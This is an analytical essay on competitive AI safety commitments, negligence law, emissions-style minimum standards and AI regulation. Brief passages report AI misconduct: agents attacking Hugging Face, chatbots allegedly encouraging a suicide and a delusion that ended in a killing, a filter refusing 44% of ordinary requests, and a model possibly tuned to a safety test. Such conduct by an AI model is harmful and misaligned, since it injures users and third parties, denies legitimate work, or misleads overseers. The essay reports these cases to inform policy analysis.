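Suppose a rival builds a much better filter and keeps it secret. Anthropic then has no strong evidence of an improvement, so its promise doesn't require it to match the filter. If the rival publishes the filter's results but not its design, Anthropic may know that the filter is better without knowing what it would cost to build. Anthropic then couldn't judge whether the condition on cost was met.

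An outside evaluator could confirm the results, but the rival could insist on redactions to avoid helping its competitors, as Anthropic did with METR. The upleveling promise also doesn't require Anthropic to look for better practice elsewhere.

Some safeguards suit only the company that invented them. A rival might, for example, offer its AI only on phones it manufactures and disable any phone whose owner tries to make a weapon. Anthropic does not sell phones, so it could not copy this at comparable cost and would not be expected to. But it might achieve the same protection cheaply by checking its customers' identities. The promise as worded would not require those checks, because its condition concerns the cost of the rival's mitigation. A stricter promise would apply whenever Anthropic could reach the same level of safety at comparable cost by any method.

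A rival that refuses to disclose anything causes the most trouble for the promise that depends on all close competitors. Suppose there are four of them, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence that any given one is careful. If the four chances are independent, the condition is met about 41% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

With a single close rival, the figure would be 80%. To reach 80% with four rivals, Anthropic would need a chance of nearly 95% for each. If one rival discloses nothing, the overall figure is zero, however open the other three are.

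The four chances may well not be independent. If all four rivals submitted to the same audit, strong evidence might be available about all of them or none, and the figure would remain 80%. It would be 20% in the worst case, where evidence is never missing for more than one rival at a time.

Anthropic could have required strong evidence about at least three of the four rivals. On the same assumptions, that condition would be met about 82% of the time, twice as often as the current one. But Anthropic would then sometimes have to wait while a careless fourth rival went ahead, which is what it wrote the condition to avoid. The current promise works best when only one or two companies are close behind.

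### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Some developers have also reserved the right to lower their safety standards to match their competitors'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared the risk of their models with that of competitors' models. This comparison concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

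Three of these companies wrote fairly specific clauses. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind quotations below come from Williams and colleagues, and OpenAI's come from the announcement of its 2025 framework.

| Developer and date | When it could relax its safeguards or protocols | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe | Only in consultation with governmental authorities |
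| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without "equivalent" mitigations | Anthropic would press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None in the quoted sentence |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | If its model lacked "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Applies to levels of security |
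| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and remain more protective |

Anthropic made its clause much broader in 2024. The clause had applied when a rogue developer was about to cause a catastrophe, and the new version applied when a rival was on course to cross a threshold. Anthropic removed the clause in its 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind narrowed its clause in September 2025. The current edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April, so the older wording may no longer be in force.

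OpenAI's clause comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. The company began to rewrite the framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September 2026 it was still applying the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses the framework's thresholds to declare Astra the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities, and refers readers to the 2025 update.

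OpenAI's limits are stricter than the others, but its promise to remain more protective than the rival guarantees little by itself. If OpenAI's filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stops 50, OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 51 and still keep the promise. A condition that is harder to meet is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it does.

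The best argument for such clauses concerns deliberate misuse. If attackers move to the least protected model, a company that keeps its filter annoys its own customers and stops few attackers. This assumes that the least protected model is just as capable, that attackers can find it, and that its developer won't fix it soon.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can assess a rival's model and safeguards. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, for example, it applied stronger protections although it had not determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards are harder to judge because some are secret and others can't be observed from outside the company.

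The argument fails for accidents even with perfect information. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users would harm ten people. If a company with 500 million users then relaxes its safeguards to the same level, it would harm another 500. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths and do more damage than with either alone.

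Small concessions may add up too. Each company might accept slightly more risk because the increase seems minor next to the risk from what others have released, and that higher level then becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company would hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

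Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent clause for lowering its existing protections, but the company can still use comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead with a risky model. If such a comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where its models add little to them.

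Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could lower, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that Anthropic may have to raise. The table shows how this affects a company in a close race.

| What Anthropic knows about its close rivals | Policy before February 2026 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Keep strong safeguards | Match them, delaying if necessary |
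| One has weak safeguards | May lower its own | Carry out its own plans; no duty to delay |
| Too little to tell | Keep strong safeguards | Carry out its own plans; no duty to delay |

The two policies differ most when Anthropic knows too little about other developers' models. This may usually be the case, because developers reveal so little about their most capable models.

### When promises help and when everyone waits

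Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard. The numbers below are one company's payoffs, counting both its profits and its benefit from a safer world.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company does not adopt** | 2 | 1 |

The company does better by adopting if its rival adopts (3 rather than 2) and by not adopting if its rival doesn't (1 rather than 0). If p is the chance that the rival adopts, adopting is worth 3p on average and not adopting is worth 1 + p, so adopting is better when p is above one half. A believable promise can raise each company's estimate of p above one half, and then both adopt without being forced to.

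Now suppose that leaving the work to the rival is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the company would win the rival's customers. The company then does better without the safeguard whatever the rival does, and may break its promise in secret. A promise can still help if each company would drop its safeguard after catching the other cheating. A company that cheats then gets 4 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is above one third, cheating brings less on average than the 3 that honest companies get, so inspection matters more here than goodwill.

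If two trustworthy developers each promise to adopt the safeguard once the other has, they can keep their word by both adopting it or by both waiting forever. Anthropic's wording carries this risk. If OpenAI copied Appendix A exactly, and the two companies were level and neither could yet make a strong argument for safety, neither would be obliged to delay. They could avoid this by each promising to adopt the safeguard on 1 March if the other had signed the same promise by 1 February. An evaluator with access to both companies could confirm that they had kept the promise.

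General upleveling does not have this problem, because it takes effect when any one company improves. It could even make going first less risky, because a company that knows its rivals will soon spend similar sums on the same safeguard need not fear a lasting disadvantage. But the rivals must have made the promise, so Anthropic's promise reassures a competitor that wants to go first, but not Anthropic itself. Williams and Freund welcome the promise as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to make similar ones.

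Anthropic's other promises could also give competitors a reason to be open. A rival that proves its own models safe brings Anthropic closer to a duty to delay, which helps that rival commercially. But competitors gain nothing by publishing such evidence as long as one close competitor publishes none.

### The case for an honest condition

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny for breaking that promise, and a pause would have been a visible sacrifice that could have moved governments to act. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies going ahead would not cause the same alarm. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

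Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's decision to drop the promise after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could also have kept the promise in its policy but used the old escape clause about rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly and explain why. Many people had believed the old promise was unconditional, and Anthropic had not corrected them, although the escape clause was in a footnote.

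The best defence of conditional promises is that people who rely on a promise that a company will abandon under pressure are worse off than people who know a promise's limits. A condition also lets others see what they can do to bring about the safer outcome. If Anthropic will wait once it has strong evidence about its rivals, auditors and governments can try to supply that evidence. Anthropic calls the appendix "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often have to rely on its own judgement.

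However, Anthropic could promise more on its own than it does and still be honest about competition. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would put it at much of a disadvantage against competitors.

The collective action problem also did not dictate what Anthropic should do when it lacks information about its competitors. Anthropic could have promised to keep strong safeguards unless it had strong evidence that a close rival lacked them. That promise would still have protected it against a rival known to be careless, and would have given it a reason to find out what its competitors were doing. But a careless rival could then have held Anthropic back by hiding its own carelessness.

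## How courts and regulators turn good practice into a duty

Anthropic ended its promise to pause by publishing a new policy. A company cannot end a legal duty that way. Judges and regulators sometimes decide what a duty requires by looking at what the more careful companies already do.

In the United States, the duty most likely to matter comes from negligence, the part of tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) that deals with carelessness. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Makers of defective products face stricter rules, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

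### Custom and the standard of care

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable party in the defendant's position. A jury usually decides whether the defendant met it, based on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

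Juries often hear evidence of custom, meaning what other companies in the same trade usually do. If most of them take a precaution, it is probably well known and affordable, so a company that omits it should be able to explain why. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

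Following custom helps a defendant too, but it is not a complete defence. If it were, companies in a trade could lower their legal duty by all neglecting the same precaution.

Medicine is the main exception, because many American courts judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Ramakrishnan notes that the legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have proposed a professional standard of this kind for AI developers. Depending on how courts applied it, a developer that omitted a safeguard might be able to defend itself by showing that most of its rivals had omitted it too.

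### The T.J. Hooper

The classic American case on custom arose from a voyage in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its line, though the crews survived.

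A radio station at Arlington had broadcast warnings. The master of another tug on the same route learned of the morning forecast, saw his barometer falling and took shelter behind the breakwater. Three other tugs followed him in, partly because of his example. The evening forecast was worse, and it came before the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* passed the breakwater, but neither tug had a working radio. Their owner had not supplied any, and the private sets on board, which the court described as partly a toy, were out of order.

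The owners of the lost coal argued that a tug without a radio was unfit for the voyage. According to the summary of *The T.J. Hooper* in the online casebook H2O, they had evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecasts. The tug company could reply that only one tug line on the coast supplied its boats with radios.

The company lost in the trial court and again on appeal. Learned Hand's appeal opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) became one of the most cited in American tort law. In the passage on radios, which Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints for economics students, Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care. But he said it never defines reasonable care, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts ultimately decide what care is required, and that some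 precautions are so important that a company cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else did too.

Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. He found that tug owners had no settled custom, since some boats had radios and others did not. He reasoned that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". He also relied on evidence that a suitable radio was cheap, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges great protection.

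This is very close to the idea of a demonstrated standard. One tug line had shown that a company could equip its boats with radios, and the cost was small. The court then expected the same of a competitor that had not done so, even though the competitor had never promised anyone a radio and no statute required one.

The facts were worse for the tug company than they appear in Hand's opinion. As the legal scholar Richard Epstein pointed out in 1992, the trial judge had found the use of radio on coastal tugs almost universal, because he counted the sets that crews brought aboard themselves. By that count, the company was behind nearly everyone, not just one careful rival. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for holding a whole industry to the practice of its leader than Hand's language suggests.

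### Suing a developer that left out a safeguard

Suppose developer A publishes a paper describing a filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons and the tests A ran on it. Like Anthropic's latest design, the filter adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and refuses very few harmless requests. Engineers at developer B discuss the paper, but B decides not to build a similar filter. A year later, a man uses B's model to make a nerve agent and injures twenty people, who sue B.

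They must first show that B had a duty to protect them from a criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's crime only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. B will struggle to argue this if its own safety framework lists chemical weapons among the dangers of its models. But courts have some discretion over what counts as foreseeable, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for shootings that were easy to foresee. Courts in different states may likewise disagree about AI developers.

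Next, the victims must show a breach. A's filter is not a custom, because only one company uses it, but it is evidence that B could have protected people at low cost. Hand later suggested a way to weigh such evidence, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about another barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

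burden < reduction in probability × size of the harm

If the filter would have cost B $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 0.5%, it would have prevented an expected $50 million of harm a year, and B was careless to omit it. B's executives might have concluded that the filter wasn't worth the money because they considered only the sales and recruits they would lose if people noticed it was missing, but a jury would also count the harm to strangers.

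The burden of a safeguard includes the legitimate use it blocks as well as its price, so a jury could hardly fault B for declining a filter like Anthropic's first prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic. B could also defend itself by showing that it had a different safeguard that was equally good, or that A's paper came out too late for B to act on it.

Causation may be the hardest part. The victims must show that the filter would more likely than not have prevented this particular attack. If it blocks 95% of attempts, that looks easy. But suppose the records show that the attacker would have kept trying, up to twenty times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter would have blocked all of them is about 36%:

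0.95 ^ 20 ≈ 0.36

On these figures the attacker would probably have got through anyway, and B would win. The victims would have the stronger argument only if he had been likely to give up after thirteen attempts or fewer. B could also argue that the attacker would have used another company's model. Unlike a tug master, who has every reason to heed a storm warning, an attacker has every reason to look for a way around a filter.

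Finally, the harm must be of a kind the law recognises. Negligence law clearly covers physical injury and property damage, but Ramakrishnan points out that it covers purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. For example, if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone.

### Doubts about relying on lawsuits

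Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best foundation for AI liability because it is flexible. The duty to take reasonable care applies to a company that lets thieves steal its model or causes an accident with a model it uses only internally, while product rules may not. He also thinks stricter rules could discourage developers from releasing useful models, since they would pay for the harm but not be paid for much of the public benefit.

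He proposes two changes. First, courts could hold developers responsible for carelessly releasing an AI agent that does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. That would help the defrauded customer. Second, if a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the victim's family should be able to put the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The family could probably find that proof, but the expense of searching for it could force them to accept a small settlement.

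Ramakrishnan finds it especially disturbing that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, and neither change would solve this problem. In the nerve-agent case, a memo in which B's engineers recommended A's filter would be the victims' best evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise B not to let its engineers evaluate rivals' safeguards at all. The same threat could make A hesitate to publish data on the attacks its filter fails to stop, even though a demonstrated standard depends on such openness.

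Victims also cannot recover more than the company is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the company had no financial reason to guard against the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that suits can take years, that most end in settlements, which set no precedent, and that many of the experts who could advise a jury have close ties to the companies. They regard tort law as a supplement to regulation, and Ramakrishnan urgently calls for regulation.

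No American court is known to have decided whether a developer was negligent because it lacked a safeguard that a rival had shown to be practical. The best-known case to come close is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025. The parties agreed to settle it in January 2026, along with four related suits, so no jury considered what a careful chatbot company would have done. Other families have since sued OpenAI. One complaint alleges that a man killed his mother after ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

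Under a 2025 California law, a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not specify how careful the company should have been.

### A minimum computed from the best performers

A court decides what was reasonable after someone has suffered harm, but a legislature can set the standard in advance without choosing a number. Under section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates minimum standards for factories from the results of the cleanest ones. The section covers hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and benzene. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2014) defines these as the pollutants on an official list.

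In 1990 Congress let the EPA start from what factories had already achieved when setting limits for pollutants. Previously the agency had to work out what level of each pollutant was safe, and in twenty years it had regulated only seven.

Section 112(d)(3) contains separate rules for new and existing sources, a source being roughly a plant:

- For a new source, the standard must be at least as strict as the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source".
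- For existing sources in a category with 30 or more members, it must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%.
- For existing sources in a category with fewer than 30 members, it must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best five.

The EPA can set limits stricter than these minimums after considering costs, but it cannot use cost to justify weaker ones. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), a federal appeals court threw out limits for brick kilns partly because the agency had excluded the most effective technology as too difficult for other kilns to install. A neighbouring section on waste incinerators, as published by govinfo, also uses the best controlled similar unit and the best 12%.

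Imagine the same rule for AI. Seven developers take one safety test, and their models fail in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 and 50% of runs. There are fewer than 30 of them, so the minimum for existing models is the average of the best five:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3%

A new model must at least match the best result, 1%. The developers at 4% and 5% are among the best five but would still have to improve their existing models, and the two at the bottom would have to improve theirs a great deal.

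Now suppose the developers at 4% and 5% leave the market. The best five are then all five, including the worst:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 20 + 50) ÷ 5 = 15.2%

| Developers' failure rates | Minimum for existing models | Minimum for new models |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 and 50% | 3% | 1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 20 and 50% | 15.2% | 1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 20 and 90% | 23.2% | 1% |

As the last row shows, the worst developer could even loosen the rule by getting worse. If its rate rose from 50% to 90%, the developer at 20% would comply without changing anything. Because there are so few frontier developers, a legislator who borrowed this formula would do better to average the best two or three.

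The rule for new models doesn't have this weakness, and it would matter more, because frontier developers release new models every few months and soon retire the old ones. But it depends heavily on one result. If the leader scored 1% by luck, or by tuning its model to the test, every competitor would have to match a level of safety that nobody had achieved.

The minimum would also depend on how the regulator defined categories. The EPA can distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant. If a regulator put the developers at 20% and 50% in a separate category, perhaps because they release their models' weights, the minimum for their existing models would be 35%. A regulator would hear arguments like Mistral's complaint that safety ratings penalise open models.

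The process under the Clean Air Act is also slow. Existing plants can have up to three years to comply, and the EPA must review its standards only every eight years. Courts have held that the EPA need not recalculate the minimum in these reviews, so a better result by the leading company does not automatically raise the standard for everyone else. An AI regulator on this timetable would be enforcing standards set several generations of models ago.

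### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan has based energy-efficiency targets on the best product on the market. Under its Top Runner programme, officials find the most efficient refrigerator, car or air conditioner in each class, consider how far the technology is likely to improve, and set a target that every manufacturer must meet some three to ten years later. After the deadline, they can set another target based on the new best product.

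The government reported large improvements in energy efficiency from the early rounds:

| Product | Period (fiscal years) | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 1997 to 2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998 to 2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Television sets | 1997 to 2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |

These figures show that within about seven years whole industries reached a level near or above what the best product had suggested was possible, but not how much of the improvement the programme caused. Manufacturers were already making products more efficient, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in Japan without the programme. The targets may also have been too low, since industries beat them so easily.

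Japan's refrigerators show that manufacturers can improve a product's test results by more than they improve its performance in customers' homes. In 2006 Japan changed how it measured refrigerators' electricity use, because they were using far more in people's homes than under the old test conditions.

Top Runner is gentler than the Clean Air Act. Officials may leave out an exceptional product when setting a target, as they did with hybrid cars in the fuel-economy targets for 2015. If a company misses a target, the ministry usually gives it advice and then, if necessary, publishes its name. The company is fined only if it disobeys a formal order.

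A manufacturer also only has to meet the target on average across everything it sells in a class, so it can keep selling an inefficient model if enough customers buy its efficient ones. This makes sense for electricity, because a unit saved in one home offsets a unit wasted in another. It would be a poor rule for deliberate misuse of AI, because attackers can choose the model that fails most often. Suppose the target is a failure rate of 1%. A developer's main model, with 99% of its users, fails 0.5% of the time, and a neglected model, with the other 1% of users, fails 50% of the time. The average weighted by users is just under 1%, so the developer meets the target.

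The programme's long deadlines are better suited to AI than its use of averages, because they give followers time to copy the leader and let the leader know when its advantage will end. But even three years is a very long time for an AI developer, so a comparable scheme would need deadlines of months.

### What AI laws mean by best practice

None of the main AI laws calculates a minimum standard from the best developer's performance. They refer more loosely to the "state of the art" or to best practice. Several were not yet in force in December 2026.

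| Law | Reference to good practice | What it requires | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | State of the art | Assess and reduce severe risks, using state-of-the-art tests | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Industry-consensus best practices | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
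| New York's RAISE Act | Industry consensus best practices | Publish and follow a detailed safety framework | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 | Best practices for assessing AI | State must set criteria for independent verifiers | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's AB 1405 | Standards of independence for auditors | Auditors must register | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

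The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Its chapter on safety and security defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. In principle, one company's new method could raise the standard for others under the Code before any of them had adopted it. The Code also suggests that regulators consider wider adoption of a company's approach when the company shows that it can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

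The Code applies this high standard mainly to safety frameworks and testing. Mitigations must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attack, but a company that achieves this does not have to match the best filter in the industry. Companies must usually bring in independent outside evaluators, though the Code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already known to be safe.

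Signing the Code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to describe in their frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because the duty is to describe an approach, a company could probably satisfy the wording by explaining that it studied a rival's filter and decided not to use it. "Consensus" also implies that a practice has already spread, so the law tracks typical practice more closely than best practice, and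 a safeguard that only the leader uses would not count.

But a company must comply with whatever it writes into its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the aim as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check what they say about it. The drawback is that a vague framework is easier to comply with. A company that promises to match its best competitor takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by promising only to "consider" doing so.

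New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of a legislature turning a voluntary practice into a duty. The bill that gave the law its present form, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), says that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were disclosing enough. Compulsory disclosure was meant to bring the rest up to that level. The spread of the practice no longer depends on competitors fearing that they will lose recruits or customers.

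Like SB 53, the act mentions best practices only as something a framework must cover, although New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them. An earlier version, the 2025 text on Counsel Stack, was much stronger. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required it to review its safety protocol every year in light of changing best practices. The ban resembled a negligence standard that the state could enforce before anyone got hurt. Legislators dropped the ban from the final version but kept the duty to publish.

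Some New York legislators want to restore a substantive standard. Another bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, would direct a state office to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028, taking industry best practices into account. It has not become law.

On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

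These laws may matter most in negligence suits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, provided the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Obeying the statute helps a defendant but normally isn't conclusive. New York's act leaves room for such suits because it does not limit any remedies under existing law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). If developer B had promised a chemical-weapons filter in its framework and never built it, the victims of the nerve-agent attack would have a much easier case.

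### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

A duty to follow a framework achieves little unless someone competent checks compliance. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of competent auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian standards would fragment regulation.

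Senate Bill 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so those companies will have some say in which practices the state recognises as good.

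The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to hire a verifier. But developers have a reason to hire one, because an audit could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit of the model under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The company could show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the victims could still argue that the standard was too low. The legislators thus followed Hand's view of custom. They also specified that failing to meet such a standard does not create liability by itself.

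If a successful audit had been a complete defence, developers would have had a stronger reason to get one but almost no legal reason to do more than the audit required. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that such defences could freeze safety practices while people still understand little about AI safety.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 covers people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without being on it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have banned them from working there for a year afterwards. Joseph Bak-Coleman has complained that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules ignore recent employment and pending job offers,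 a criticism that therefore applies only partly to California's rules.

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated 18 September, Newsom told the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. He also asked for advice on whether to require every large frontier developer to embed verifiers in its offices. Amodei had made his promise about embedded evaluators six days earlier. The order does not mention that promise, but it shows how quickly one company's voluntary commitment could become an option for legislation.

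The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. These changes need new legislation, so in December 2026 a Californian developer still had to follow its own published framework and could decide how closely that framework matched the best in the industry.

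## Why matching the leader may not be enough

If companies could make the industry safe by copying its most careful member, governments would have little reason to set minimum standards of their own. The argument for relying on this kind of comparison has four premises:

- the leader's level of safety is adequate;
- its rivals can reach that level;
- they will reach it before their models become dangerous;
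- the developers that never reach it are too few or too weak to matter.

Someone who rejects one of these premises can still think Anthropic's example does some good. A rival that goes from refusing 50% of dangerous requests to refusing 90% has improved, even if 90% is too low. But comparing a rival with the leader is enough by itself only if all four premises are true.

### Whether the leader is safe enough

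A developer's relative safety is how it compares with its rivals, while its absolute safety is how unlikely its models are to do serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is relevant to both because it ranks companies and grades them against fixed standards. For the summer edition, seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including plans to keep that AI under control.

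Each expert graded only the areas they knew well. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0. The table compares the results with those in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
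| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

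Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It would have done so even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Seven of the eight companies in both editions lost points, and the gap between Anthropic and the lowest of the eight grew from 1.69 to 2.19. If rivals were catching up with Anthropic, the gap should have shrunk. However, the institute had added indicators for military use and for serious incidents, which may account for some of the drop in scores.

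Anthropic can come first overall with a D+ in existential safety because that area makes up only a sixth of its score. Even an F would have left it with about 2.4, still ahead of OpenAI. The reviewers thought none of the top three companies had an explicit strategy for existential safety, but graded them above the rest because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

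Comparing companies with one another won't reveal the gaps that they all share. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers measure how much better people with access to a model do at a dangerous task than people without it. A company could match Anthropic in every respect and still not know how much its model helps people with dangerous tasks.

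The index has serious weaknesses as a measure of absolute safety. The institute relies mostly on public documents and acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also cannot easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. The four companies that did not answer its survey hold the bottom four places, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is a political position more than a safety practice.

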